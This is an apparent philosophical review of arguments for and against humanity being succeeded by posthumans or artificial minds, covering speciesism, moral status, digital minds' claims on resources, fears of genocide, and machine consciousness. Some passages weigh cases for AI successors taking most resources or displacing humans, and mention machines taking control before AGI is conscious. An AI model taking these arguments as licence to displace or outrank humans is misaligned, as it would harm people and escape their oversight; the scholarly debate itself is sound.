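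Williams then imagines the arrival of aliens who are benevolent, reasonable and much better than us at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much attachment to one's own species causes trouble, so they propose to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate, and others would resist under a banner such as "Defend humanity". Williams thinks the resisters would be appealing to an ethical idea we already have, loyalty to one's species, much as Basque separatists appeal to loyalty to the Basques. We rarely spell it out because no other creature on Earth can respond with a loyalty of its own.

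In a harder version of the case, Williams supposes the aliens conclude that our prejudices are incurable and that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. People who had accepted the first proposal on impartial principles might have to accept our removal too. If they were reluctant, they could not rule out that their reluctance was just another self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks that then the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

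The weak point is the assumption that loyalty to a group can justify itself. A white supremacist could also ask which side you are on, and Williams concedes that lies and violence often accompany group loyalties. He also argues that species differs from race. A white man who thinks the only question about black people is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, but that is the only question about animals, because they can't ask us to justify ourselves. Posthumans could ask. Williams recognises this, and says that anyone who thought the aliens raised only a question about how to treat them would have seriously underestimated the problem. Posthumans might hear "because we're human" much as we hear "because we're white", so his defence works better for eating chicken than for resisting posthumans.

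*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) defends Williams against several complaints from Savulescu, including that species membership is arbitrary and that Williams relies on internalism about reasons, the view that a consideration gives you a reason to act only if it connects with something you already care about. Internalism poses a problem for opponents of succession whether or not it is true. If it is true, someone like Richard Sutton, who sees nothing sacred in human DNA, might have no reason based on species membership to resist succession. If it is false, opponents still have to explain why he should be loyal to a species he doesn't feel loyal to.

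### Whether people favour humans or persons

In *What's wrong with speciesism?*, Kagan (2016) says he long found Singer's charge compelling but now doubts that Singer has shown speciesism to be a mere prejudice. GREEA's *New paper of F. Jaquet* reports that the philosopher François Jaquet restates Kagan's criticism as a dilemma about the principle of equal consideration. If the principle means that equally strong interests always count equally, it faces counterexamples. Many people will reject it because they think a murderer's interest in freedom counts for less than an innocent person's. If it means that equally strong interests count equally unless their owners differ in a morally relevant way, nearly everyone will accept it, but it begs the question, because the two sides disagree about whether species is such a difference. Singer replies in *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2015) that Kagan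 has misconstrued both the argument and the principle.

Even if Kagan is right about Singer, his view does little to support favouring humanity, because he thinks most of us are not speciesists. *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, an Oxford blog post about a lecture he gave, mentions his example of Superman. Nobody thinks Superman matters less because he belongs to another species. Kagan thinks we favour persons, a category that could include posthumans.

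Some humans are never persons because of severe cognitive impairment. To explain why they might still count for more than animals, Kagan suggests that it matters whether an individual could have been a person. He calls this view modal personism, and he is not confident that anyone can defend it. McMahan (2015), in *On 'Modal Personism'*, distinguishes a person who survives brain damage from someone born without the genes for a brain that could support a person's mental life. He doubts that someone born without those genes could have been a person. Modal personism might give severely impaired humans a higher status than animals, but it would give ordinary humans no priority over posthuman persons.

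The Superman example is weaker than it looks. Smolkin, in *Kagan on Speciesism and Modal Personism*, objects to the kind of argument Kagan uses to show that most people are not speciesists. The example also concerns Superman's moral status, and believing that others have equal moral status is compatible with partiality. A father can believe that every child in the school matters as much as his own and still run to his own first in a fire. Similarly, someone can think Superman matters as much as any human and still hope that humans, not Kryptonians, inherit the Earth.

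### Keeping a valuable thing when a better one is available

*Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen 2011) defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. Cohen thinks that if you happily destroy a fine statue to make way for a slightly better one, you treat the first as a mere vessel for aesthetic value. A conservative about value can start from this bias to argue for preserving humanity, without claiming that humans matter more than other persons.

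1. If something is valuable for its own sake, we have reason to preserve it even when we could replace it with something better.
2. Humanity is valuable for its own sake.
3. Therefore, we have reason to preserve humanity even if its successors would be better.

The second premise comes from Frick's view that humanity has final value. Humanity's members come and go, but that need not be an obstacle. One of Cohen's favourite examples was All Souls College in Oxford, which has outlived many generations of fellows.

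A review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a collection that includes Cohen's paper, describes the bias Cohen defends as non-absolute. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes an earlier version in which Cohen asks readers not to expect him to say how much weight the bias should have against competing truths. Refusing a world with several times as much happiness is harder to justify than refusing a slightly better statue, but Cohen gives no way of telling when the gain is large enough to outweigh the bias.

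Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, questions whether everything valuable for its own sake gives us a reason to preserve it. We don't have reason to keep a sandcastle for ever, and nobody holds on to a pleasant sensation when a better one is available. He also imagines that we could exchange a fake second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*, written by Averroes, for the lost original. Cohen's principle gives us a reason to keep the fake, if it is valuable for its own sake, but no reason to recover the original. Likewise, if successors had already replaced humans and could bring us back only by giving up their own place, the principle would favour the successors. Cohen's bias is therefore at least not speciesist, since it favours whatever valuable thing already exists.

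Nebel prefers to limit conservatism to valuable beings for whom things can go well or badly, and to base it on concern for their good. This covers living people but probably not humanity itself, because it is hard to see what could be good for the species beyond what is good for its members. If Nebel is right, we have a conservative reason not to replace living people, but this reason doesn't apply when the population dwindles because people choose not to have children.

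Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, can explain Cohen's examples by treating historical significance as a source of final value, as Sass (2021) points out in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*. Humanity's long history would then count in favour of keeping humanity, but a good enough replacement could outweigh that history.

### Why humanity's survival matters to us

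Scheffler bases conservatism on our attachments. On his view, as Nebel explains it, to value something is partly to see ourselves as having reasons to cherish and preserve it. If the thing is worth valuing, we do have those reasons. Valuing also involves attachment, which requires acquaintance, and we can be acquainted only with things that exist. So we cannot yet value a future successor, however wonderful, in the way we value humanity.

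Scheffler's view makes the reason to preserve humanity depend on how people feel. Someone who doesn't value humanity has no such reason, and people who grew up with artificial friends might become as attached to them as to other humans. The view supports a preference for humanity now, but that preference could weaken once successors existed and people grew attached to them.

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler considers a world in which everyone becomes infertile but nobody dies early. He expects that many people would lose interest in much of what they do, from medical research to the arts, and concludes that we depend on there being people after us more than we realise. This is a conjecture about psychology, though a plausible one. But his imagined world has no posthuman successors, so it helps explain why we would dread an empty planet more than why such successors would be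 no consolation.

### Families, forests and descendants

Nina Panickssery opposes succession because she prefers her own kind, a preference she considers part of her biology. She prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits, and she would not sterilise or kill her relatives to replace them with smarter and kinder people. She accepts gradual evolution, and to show how replacement differs from it, she imagines chimpanzees raising llamas for meat. The llamas eventually become very clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet.

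A reader replied that people also have a hardwired urge to hurt those who oppose them, and that they can work hard to restrain it. So a preference isn't acceptable just because it is natural. Panickssery could answer that people are more likely to endorse their love of family after reflection than their vindictiveness. Extending that partiality from family to species is harder to defend. We love our relatives largely because we have shared our lives with them, which we haven't done with most humans. If common ancestry justified partiality towards a species, it would seem to justify partiality towards a race as well.

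Another critic of succession tells a story in which a stranger offers a walker in a forest to replace the trees with greener plastic plants, and the birds with drones that have more of whatever she likes about birds. When she says she prefers real plants, he asks what she likes about them and promises more of every quality she names. The critic suggests that we can't list everything we value in a forest, let alone in love or happiness, so a replacement designed from a list would leave something out.

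Some readers thought the example unfair, because a plastic forest is obviously worse than a real one. One described an actual improvement, with trees the size of redwoods that bear peaches or walnuts, mushrooms that glow at night, and bears and wolves that never attack people. The same reader noted that loggers had cut down 96 per cent of the old redwood forest on America's West Coast, and that many of the forests people now love grew up after logging. But the reader would not want the improved forest everywhere, because variety has value too. The story is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to have completely specified human value, but it doesn't show that nothing could be better than what we have.

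The forest critic also recommends a "certain territoriality", in which people protect their own part of the universe without having to justify their goals objectively. A reader objected that AI companies could then feel equally free to build successors, and the successors could feel equally free to take over. This objection seems right, because permission to pursue one's own goals gives little protection against rivals who have the same permission, unless there are also limits on what people may do to one another.

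In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson (2026) accepts partiality but wants to extend it to AIs. He observes that evolved things tend to be wary of coexisting rivals but indulgent towards their descendants, even very different ones. He says that in the general theory of Darwinian selection, a thing's descendants are the similar later things that it causes and that tend to cause more of the same. DNA is only one way of producing them. He argues that AIs are literally our descendants and deserve our indulgence, because they are inheriting our culture and will inherit much of our behaviour.

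Several readers answered that using the word "descendants" more broadly doesn't extend the affection people have for their children to everything the word then covers. Hanson's own examples support them. He allows that if you kick a pebble and it knocks other pebbles in the same direction, those pebbles are technically your descendants, though not very valuable ones. Nobody has a reason to cherish a pebble on that account, so descent in this sense can't be what makes partiality towards children reasonable. The fact that evolved creatures indulge their descendants also doesn't show that they should.

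Hanson says that the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit more of our features, most need our support, are more likely to spread widely, and do the least harm to our other descendants. AIs that pushed our grandchildren aside would do poorly by the last of these standards. His contrast between descendants and rivals is also less clear than he suggests, because AIs will exist alongside us as soon as we build them. Children also exist alongside us, but no child grows up able to displace the human race.

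### How much priority humans could claim

People who accept some partiality towards humans still have to decide how much. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong 2026), a review of three books on non-human minds, shows how a large enough non-human population could outweigh that partiality. On one widely held principle, we owe beings concern in proportion to their capacity for experiences such as pleasure and pain. If an average insect has a millionth of a human's capacity, the world's roughly 10¹⁹ insects together have as much as 10¹³ humans, about 1,250 times the present population. Human interests would then outweigh those of insects only if we gave them more than 1,250 times the weight that capacity alone justifies. Few parents would think it right to spare their own child a pain by inflicting the same pain on 1,250 other children.

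Artificial minds could outnumber us in the same way. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine a planet covered in server farms that have a one per cent chance of hosting a hundred trillion blissfully happy minds, while a moderate number of humans live modestly as janitors and maintenance workers. The expected number of happy minds is a trillion, about 125 times the number of people alive today. Humanity would survive, but it would have a small claim on the planet's resources.

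In *The Moral Circle*, one of the books under review, Jeff Sebo allows humans some priority. He thinks special relationships can justify it, and so can our often being better placed to help people near us. He says our species is still at an early stage and has a right and a duty to take care of itself, though it might eventually owe most of its resources to non-humans. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong wonder whether Sebo's principles permit even this. If the interests of fish and insects vastly outweigh ours, they argue, advising humans to favour themselves a little less is like advising a murderous slave owner to beat his slaves slightly less often.

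They argue only that if certain common ethical principles are correct, humanity deserves much less priority than it gets. One author is tempted to accept that conclusion, while the other would rather change the principles. The insect calculation can reasonably lead a reader to either response, since it also illustrates well what can go wrong when we add up tiny amounts of welfare.

To correct for human bias, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine an alien visitor who weighs the interests of every sentient being on Earth, and they doubt that the visitor would put humans first. Williams distrusted such impartial observers. He argued that if all the suffering in the world were as vivid to us as our own, it would be an unendurable nightmare, and we would annihilate the planet if we could. This is a strong objection to trying to live as an impartial observer, but a less convincing reason never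 to ask what one would think, because people can take suffering into account without feeling all of it.

### Preferring humans and harming others for their sake

Partiality can mean favouring someone or harming others for that person's benefit. A mother may pay for her daughter's piano lessons even if the boy next door would learn faster, but she may not break his fingers so that her daughter wins the competition. By the same reasoning, humans may decline to build successors and spend the money on their own children, but they may not wipe out a peaceful colony of conscious posthumans for fear of being outnumbered.

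Rescue is a harder case. Partiality might permit a human sailor to give the last place in a lifeboat to a human instead of a posthuman, but it would equally permit a posthuman sailor to choose the posthuman. Posthumans might come to control most of the means of rescue, so relying on partiality could leave humans worse off.

If successors attack humans, the humans may fight back for the same reason they may fight human attackers, so self-defence doesn't depend on loyalty to the species. This doesn't permit them to attack successors who have done nothing, or to punish a couple merely for raising an artificial child.

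Partiality toward humans adds little to the case against a project that would kill people. If a laboratory planned to kill a thousand people to create better beings, the plan would be wrong because the victims had a right not to be killed. Killing a thousand posthumans to make room for humans would be just as wrong. Panickssery's example of killing her relatives is persuasive largely because of the same right, since killing a stranger's relatives would be wrong too. Basing the objection on loyalty weakens it, because people who feel no loyalty to humanity could think it didn't apply to them.

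Consequentialists who don't believe in such rights might give human welfare extra weight instead. That would rule out killing a thousand people for a small gain, but not for a large enough one.

Partiality matters most when nobody's rights are at stake. If people freely stopped having children and left the Earth to kind and happy successors, someone who loved humanity could still be sorry to see it end. She could vote against spending public money on successors, have children herself and try to persuade others to have children too, but her love for humanity would not entitle her to force them.

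## Whether posthumans would count for more than humans, and threaten them

Someone who favours humans out of loyalty can still accept that posthumans would have the same moral status as humans. Some philosophers suspect that posthumans might have a higher status, and might then be entitled to sacrifice humans, much as most people think humans are entitled to experiment on monkeys. Other writers fear that posthumans would kill humans whether or not they were entitled to. Posthumans who behaved morally would not murder us, but they could still sacrifice us if morality allowed it.

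### Status as a threshold and as a scale

Moral status could come on a scale or depend on a threshold. If it comes on a scale, a being's status rises with some capacity, such as the ability to reason about what to do, just as every extra pound makes you slightly richer. If it depends on a threshold, any being with enough of the capacity has full status, and having more makes no difference. The right to vote works this way in most democracies, where every citizen over 18 has one vote, regardless of age.

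If moral status rises with the ability to reason, it would be worse to murder a judge than an impulsive teenager who reasons less well, which is hard to accept. A threshold view, which gives equal status to everyone above a certain level of ability, fits the belief that all persons are equal. But its defenders still have to explain why a small difference in ability matters so much at the threshold when a huge difference above it doesn't matter at all.

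The philosopher Allen Buchanan defends the threshold in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). On the account he prefers, a person is a being that can reason about what to do, hold others accountable and answer to them in turn. Everyone who can do this has the same status, however well they do it. Enhancing the capacity would therefore produce "an enhanced person", not a being of some higher kind. Buchanan points out that people already differ greatly in these abilities, and we still believe they are equal. He also challenges anyone who believes in a higher threshold to describe it, though he admits that being unable to imagine one doesn't prove the idea incoherent.

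Equal status would not guarantee humans equal political influence. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* describes a worry that Buchanan and others have discussed. Adults run political institutions that are too complicated for children and some people with cognitive disabilities, and most people think adults have a right to do so. Posthumans capable of much more sophisticated cooperation might have a similar right to run institutions that no ordinary human could understand. Humans would then keep their right to life but lose political influence.

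### Whether a status above ours is possible

McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, doubts that anyone is strictly inviolable. Most people accept that it could be right to kill one innocent person if this were the only way to save enough others from murder. McMahan imagines "supra-persons", who live longer than we do, have a greater capacity for well-being, and have minds that exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the cleverest animals. If killing one human would require saving about a thousand others, he finds it plausible that saving 900 supra-persons might be enough, whereas killing one supra-person might require saving 1,100 humans, or even 2,000.

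McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that posthumans would not count for more than humans merely by having more of the same abilities. But self-consciousness seems to have emerged when evolution improved several simpler capacities together, and further improvement might produce something equally new. Supra-persons might have a kind of free will that many philosophers think humans lack. They might also experience another being's mental states from the inside while reflecting on them from their own point of view. McMahan finds it "too congenial to be true" that the only important line should fall between us and animals, though he says his speculations prove nothing.

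His examples show how a being could be a better moral agent than any human, but it is less clear that they show it would have a higher status. We admire a saint far more than a petty thief, but we don't think a surgeon may kill the thief for his organs more readily than the saint.

Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, argues that a moral status higher than ours is probable. He calls beings who have it "post-persons" and the rest of us "mere persons". He compares moral status to placement in a language school, which may put everyone with a moderate knowledge of Spanish into the intermediate class, despite small differences between them, and still have an advanced class for people who know much more. Personhood could be a similar threshold. All humans would be equal because they fall within one band, but a sufficiently enhanced being might belong to the next.

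Agar has an ingenious reply to those who ask for a description of the higher status. If the status depends on a cognitive capacity, anyone who fully understood that capacity would already have it, just as anyone who fully understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem can reproduce the main steps of the proof. Since we lack it, we should expect to be unable to describe the higher status even if it exists. He grants that we would also be unable to describe it if it did not exist.

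He argues that it probably exists, starting with the levels we know. Rocks have zero status, sentient animals such as sheep have some, and persons have more. The ability to reason about what to do has no known upper limit, so he thinks the vast range above us probably contains further levels. He compares this with the search for intelligent life on other planets, which extrapolates from only one inhabited planet.

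The induction is weak, because whether a series continues depends on what its levels are for. Babies can't vote, teenagers in some countries can vote in local elections, and adults can vote in all elections, but it doesn't follow that the very old must have some further kind of vote. If full status means being someone to whom others must justify themselves, there may be no higher status.

Agar also thinks we should defer to cleverer beings if they sincerely told us that they had a higher status. He accepts that 0.999… equals 1 because better mathematicians say so, although it still seems absurd to him. But mathematicians gain nothing from that equation, while post-persons would gain a great deal from outranking us. Their sincerity wouldn't show that they were right, since many aristocrats also sincerely believed in their own superiority.

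Sparrow (2012) points out in *The Perils of Post-Persons* that a higher moral status is easier to imagine if status depends on interests. Some utilitarians hold that humans outrank many animals because humans can want to go on living. Beings who were telepathic or lived for hundreds of centuries would have interests that we lack, so by the same reasoning they might outrank us. Sparrow thinks Buchanan's account doesn't rule out a higher status either. Creatures who lived for 100,000 years might regard us as gadflies who can't hold a thought long enough to reason. But they could be wrong, since a man who can't follow physics can still ask a physicist not to kill him and understand her answer.

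### Whether creating post-persons would wrong everyone else

Agar assumes that post-persons would always treat us exactly as we deserved, so his case against creating them does not depend on their being cruel.

1. Enough cognitive enhancement would probably create beings with a higher status than ours.
2. They would be entitled to sacrifice mere persons for the sake of large benefits to themselves.
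3. Mere persons would receive too little in return.
4. Nobody has a duty to create post-persons.
5. Therefore, it is wrong to risk creating them.

The step about sacrifice depends on a contrast between emergencies and opportunities. Agar thinks it acceptable to sacrifice a few nuclear workers to stop a reactor from destroying a town. But we don't allow doctors to perform lethal experiments on unwilling people, even when the research promises great benefits. One explanation is that people are protected by their ability to reason about what to do, which we would keep if post-persons were created. Another is that people are protected because no one has a higher status than they do. Agar prefers the second because we already sacrifice beings of lower status to benefit those of higher status, as when we feed carrots to rabbits or experiment on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for humans. If he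 is right, the arrival of post-persons would by itself remove our protection. They might find us ideal subjects for medical research, since we would be their closest relatives.

Victims of such research would have no complaint against the post-persons, who would be acting rightly, but Agar thinks they could complain about whoever created the post-persons. He compares this to a famine caused by climate change. If officials rationed the remaining food fairly, people who went hungry could blame those who caused the shortage but not the officials. Post-persons would be "especially morally needy beings", and we can prevent their needs from arising by not creating them.

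Agar's explanation of why we may not experiment on people seems the less natural one. A lethal experiment on an unwilling prisoner is surely wrong because of something about the prisoner, not because no one superior to him exists. Many religious believers think that angels rank above humans, but they don't conclude that an angel may vivisect people for its own benefit. Anyone who thinks painful experiments on monkeys are wrong will hardly accept them as a model for how post-persons may treat us.

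Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to the idea of post-persons but rejects the conclusion that creating them would be wrong. He calls the harm Agar has in mind a "meta-harm", which means becoming easier to harm permissibly. Agar expects it to go uncompensated because humans do so little for the animals they use. For example, a rhesus monkey with Parkinson's disease would get an expensive new treatment only after every human patient had been treated, even though monkeys had suffered to make it possible. Douglas replies that humans often mistreat animals, whereas Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone. He therefore argues that we should compare ourselves with animals in a world where humans treated them exactly as they should. Those animals might receive generous compensation, and might be no worse off than if humans had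 never existed.

Even uncompensated harm could be outweighed by benefits to others. Douglas imagines a godlike observer deciding whether to add persons to a world that contains only other animals. The animals would be worse off, but many of the persons would have rich and fulfilling lives, and Douglas doubts that it would be wrong to create them. He adds that humans who became post-persons would benefit, provided they survived the change, because others would then have less right to sacrifice them. Persson (2013) similarly objects in *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* that even if post-persons would be bad for mere persons, they might not be bad overall, because their own benefits might outweigh our losses.

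These replies expose a gap in Agar's argument, but they rely heavily on the impersonal view. On a person-affecting view, the happiness of new beings can't justify making eight billion people liable to sacrifice. The example of the godlike observer doesn't settle the matter, since its readers are all persons and may be inclined to approve of the decision that produced them. A believer in rights can also deny that benefits to some people justify removing the protection of others. A government couldn't justify letting doctors experiment on the inhabitants of one town just by saying that many more people would come to exist and live splendidly as a result.

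### Equal status with a greater capacity for welfare

Posthumans could take almost everything from humans without having a higher moral status. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom distinguish "super-patients", whose moral status exceeds ours, from "super-beneficiaries", who gain far more welfare than we do from the same resources. A digital mind might run much faster than a brain, fitting more experience into an hour. Its designers might give it more intense pleasures that never faded with familiarity. It might also live cheaply on electricity, without needing a house. The philosopher Robert Nozick had earlier imagined a "utility monster" that enjoyed consuming resources so much that utilitarians would have to give it everything. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital technology could make such beings real.

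Suppose that one human and one digital mind share 101 units of resources. The human's welfare is the square root of the units she receives, and the mind's is ten times the square root of the units it receives. For both, each further unit of resources adds less welfare than the one before. We give equal weight to every unit of welfare, whoever enjoys it.

If the human gets *h* units and the mind gets *d*, total welfare is √*h* + 10√*d*. This total is highest when one more unit would do as much good for the human as for the mind, that is, when 1/(2√*h*) = 10/(2√*d*). So *d* = 100*h*, and the human gets one unit out of every 101.

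| Division | Human's units | Mind's units | Human's welfare | Mind's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal resources | 50.5 | 50.5 | 7.1 | 71.1 | 78.2 |
| Highest total | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| Enough for the human to survive | 5 | 96 | 2.2 | 98.0 | 100.2 |
| Nothing for the human | 0 | 101 | 0 | 100.5 | 100.5 |
| Equal welfare | 100 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Now suppose that the human dies if she gets fewer than five units. One unit would then be useless to her, and the highest total would come from letting her starve, even though her welfare gets full weight. Without that threshold, giving the mind's welfare double weight because of its higher status would lower the human's ideal share from about one per cent to a quarter of one per cent, so most of the reduction in her share comes from the difference in capacity.

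The result depends on the aim of maximising total welfare. Someone who wanted the human and the mind to be equally well off would give the human 100 units and the mind one, because the mind needs so little. Someone who thinks people can own things would ask who owned the resources to begin with. Equal moral status on Kant's understanding also includes a right not to be killed, which a person keeps even if someone else could enjoy her food more.

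Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise, such as giving digital minds 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent. Utilitarians would get nearly all the welfare they wanted, and humans could still be very rich, because digital minds might make the economy many thousands of times larger. In the example, keeping the human alive lowers the total by about 0.3 per cent. The compromise is sensible if the economy grows as much as they expect and somebody can enforce the terms. A strict maximiser would still have a reason to take the humans' 0.01 per cent.

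Agar's remark about needy beings applies here too, even if a higher status is impossible. Super-beneficiaries have no claims until somebody creates them. A couple with barely enough food for their children have a good reason not to adopt a dozen more, though any child they did adopt would deserve to eat. People who think humans ought to keep most of the world's resources therefore have a reason to object to creating such minds, because it would be much harder to refuse them a share once they exist.

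### The prediction of genocide and the proposed treaty

Annas, Andrews and Isasi predict in *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002) that posthumans would probably see ordinary humans as inferior and "fit for slavery or slaughter". Ordinary humans might expect this and kill the posthumans first. The three lawyers conclude that experiments which could alter the species are potential weapons of mass destruction, and that an unaccountable genetic engineer is a potential bioterrorist.

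Annas and colleagues propose a Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species, which they and others drafted around a conference at Boston University in September 2001. Countries that joined would have to ban, including through criminal law, any attempt to start a pregnancy with a cloned embryo or one carrying a deliberate, heritable genetic change. Annas and colleagues include cloning because they expect people who can copy a genome to try to improve it. Member countries would also supervise fertility clinics and embryo research. A conference of the parties and a secretariat would oversee the treaty, and no country could opt out of individual articles.

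Annas and colleagues also think the danger to the children would justify the ban on its own. They argue that no scientist or company has the right to redesign humanity without a decision by a body representing everyone. A ban would put the burden of proof on those who wanted to go ahead, because they would first have to get the law changed. But Annas and colleagues don't oppose such techniques in all circumstances, and they allow that cloning might save humanity if a catastrophe left everyone sterile.

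The treaty is poorly suited to preventing genocide. It would forbid parents to remove a fatal disease from their family line, although this would not make anyone posthuman. But it would allow adults to enhance themselves with drugs or implants, and it does not cover uploads or artificial minds, which could become much more powerful than any genetically altered child.

The evidence for the prediction is also thin. Annas and colleagues rely on Nancy Kress's science fiction novels and on a scenario by the biologist Lee Silver, in which parents buy genetic advantages until humanity splits into the "GenRich" and the "naturals". They dismiss the hope that everyone would have access to enhancement, noting that fewer than ten per cent of the world's people had access to contemporary medical care. Unequal access makes it likely that the rich would be enhanced first, but not that they would kill the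 poor.

Kornienko (2025), in *Creating Superhumans, Disrupting Human Nature*, doubts that gene editing would produce a separate species. Any two people differ at about three million places in their DNA, and a human and a Neanderthal would differ at roughly three times as many. She thinks enhancement is very unlikely to produce a difference of even six million. To become a separate species, enhanced people would also have to stop having children with everyone else, which she thinks only strict control of reproduction could achieve. She has also found no substantial evidence that Homo sapiens massacred the Neanderthals, who probably disappeared through a mixture of climate change, competition for resources and interbreeding.

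This is only partly reassuring. The perpetrators and victims of every known genocide belonged to the same species, so a group does not have to be a new species to commit one. The Neanderthals still died out, and if posthumans used resources better than humans did, humans might die out too, even without a war.

Sparrow offers better evidence for the fear. People treat animals with great cruelty despite believing that animal suffering matters, and they exploit apes that have as good a claim to be persons as some humans do. He therefore thinks that whether post-persons would sacrifice us matters more than whether they would be justified in doing so. Porter (2017), in *Bioethics and Transhumanism*, adds that defining persons by advanced mental capacities instead of species may not help. If posthuman intelligence exceeded ours as much as ours exceeds a beetle's, posthumans might not regard our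 capacities as advanced.

### Whether law can restrain the stronger group

Bostrom answers Annas and colleagues with his argument that laws and institutions already restrain the strong. People with severe disabilities, for example, live safely among people who could easily overpower them.

This works partly because no human is so strong that he can safely ignore the police. Thomas Hobbes observed in the seventeenth century that even the weakest person can kill the strongest by stealth or with help from others, so the strong also benefit from the law. The law protects people much less reliably when one group controls it. American slaveholders, for example, did not have to break the law to enslave people, because it treated slaves as property.

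Law is most likely to restrain posthumans if they need human cooperation, have human relatives, or believe that humans have rights. People with edited genes would probably have human parents and friends, and many would marry ordinary humans. A superintelligent machine might have no such ties and not need our help, so we might have to rely on its own values to restrain it. Annas and colleagues concentrate on genetically altered people, who seem more likely than such machines to live peacefully with humans.

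### Whether creators are to blame for what their creations do

If posthumans murdered people, the posthumans would be guilty, but creators who had reason to expect the murders would share the blame, even if they had killed nobody themselves. Similarly, a shopkeeper who sells a gun to a man who has just announced that he will shoot his wife shares the blame for her death, even though the man acts freely. Parents whose grown-up son commits murder are usually innocent, mainly because they had no reason to expect it.

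Foreseeable wrongdoing by posthumans therefore counts against creating them, and the likelier it is, the more it counts. The creators' degree of control also matters. Parents don't choose their son's character in detail, but the designers of an artificial mind might choose much of its character, or release it without knowing its character. In Agar's scenario, the creators would bear all the blame, because the post-persons would be doing nothing wrong.

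Annas and colleagues also treat violence by humans against posthumans as a reason not to create posthumans. This argument is much less convincing. Suppose a black woman and a white man want to have a child in a town where racists have threatened to kill mixed-race children. The threat may be a good reason for them to move away, but it would be outrageous to prosecute them for having the child. The state should restrain the racists. Similarly, if ordinary humans might murder harmless children because someone had altered their genes, the law should protect the children. It would be perverse to call the doctor who helped create them a terrorist because of what the murderers might do.

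## Not knowing whether successors would be conscious or good

Successors who never harmed a human could still be a poor replacement for humanity. Every argument for creating them depends on their lives having value, which Shiller stipulates. Suppose machines inherit the Earth and spend the next million years stacking bricks. If they feel nothing, nobody benefits. If they are conscious and hate the work, the world is worse than an empty one. If they love it, the only remaining objection is that they are using a planet's resources to make piles of bricks.

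How much that last complaint matters depends on what one thinks is good. A hedonist, who holds that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, has no objection to happy bricklayers. Moore, who put affection and the enjoyment of beauty above everything else, would think most of what was valuable had disappeared. Some preference utilitarians would be satisfied even with unconscious bricklayers, because they count a fulfilled preference as good whether or not anyone feels the fulfilment.

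These doubts apply mainly to artificial successors. A woman who lived to 300 would be as clearly conscious as anyone else, and she could say whether she was glad to have lived that long.

### What specialists expect

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. Eighteen worked on digital minds, 18 worked on AI research or policy, seven were professional forecasters, and 20 worked in philosophy, cognitive science or other academic fields. The other four claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience, and told respondents to consider only those with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare.

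| Question | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Are digital minds possible in principle? | 90% |
| Will anyone ever create one? | 73% |
| Will one exist by 2030? | 20% |
| By 2040? | 40% |
| By 2050? | 50% |
| By 2100? | 65% |
| Will the first arrive before AGI? | 27.5% |

Part of the gap between 90 and 73 per cent reflects many respondents' view that a catastrophe might prevent anyone from building a digital mind, rather than doubt about machine consciousness. The sample probably favours believers, because Caviola and Saad recruited partly through digital-minds research groups. They warn that they may have over-represented people who find the subject plausible or important. The digital-minds researchers gave a median chance of 50.5 per cent that a digital mind would exist by 2040, while the forecasters gave 15 per cent, though there were only seven forecasters.

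None of these figures is the chance that a particular successor would be conscious. Somebody might eventually build a conscious computer even if the machines that took over the world felt nothing. Of those surveyed, 89 per cent thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI, which the survey defined as AI that matches or outperforms humans at almost all economically valuable tasks. Caviola and Saad caution that this may partly reflect confidence that AGI is near. But if AGI does come first, machines could be able to take control from humans before any machine is conscious.

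Asking the machines whether they are conscious would not settle the question. Respondents expected only a minority of unconscious systems to claim persistently that they had experiences, and only a minority of conscious ones to deny having them. But among billions of systems, even a small minority would give many false answers.

### The argument that a subject must be alive

Many of the survey's respondents thought that consciousness depends on how a brain functions, not on what it is made of. Some argued that if a patient's neurons were gradually replaced with artificial parts and she went on thinking and talking exactly as before, it would be strange for her experience to fade unnoticed.

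Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, reject this view. They imagine a single plug that can power either an AI that begs for its life or the incubator of a premature baby, who cannot speak. They would unplug the AI and hold that this would not harm it, because it is not conscious.

1. Physicalism, the view that everything is physical, cannot explain why matter should ever give rise to feeling. A better theory treats experience as fundamental and matter as the way it appears from outside.
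2. On this theory, a conscious subject needs a boundary that it makes and maintains for itself.
3. No current AI has such a boundary.
4. Therefore, no current AI is conscious.

The boundary requires what biologists call autopoiesis, or self-production. A living cell takes in raw matter and makes the components that keep it alive. A computer draws power, but other machines made its chips, and nothing in the hardware depends on the program continuing. Bekkers and Ciaunica add that simulating a thing does not produce it. A simulated storm does not make the computer wet, and by the same reasoning a simulated mind has no experiences. They therefore call mind uploading incoherent. If they are right, a world populated only by uploads would contain no conscious beings.

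They put the probability that AI is conscious at about zero, but they do not rule out conscious machines in general. They say that their criterion is neutral about materials and that AI "happens, at present, not to meet it." An artificial organism that built itself out of raw matter might meet the criterion. Shiller's successors could in principle be such organisms, but they would then need to feed and repair themselves and might lose some of their advantage over us in using resources.

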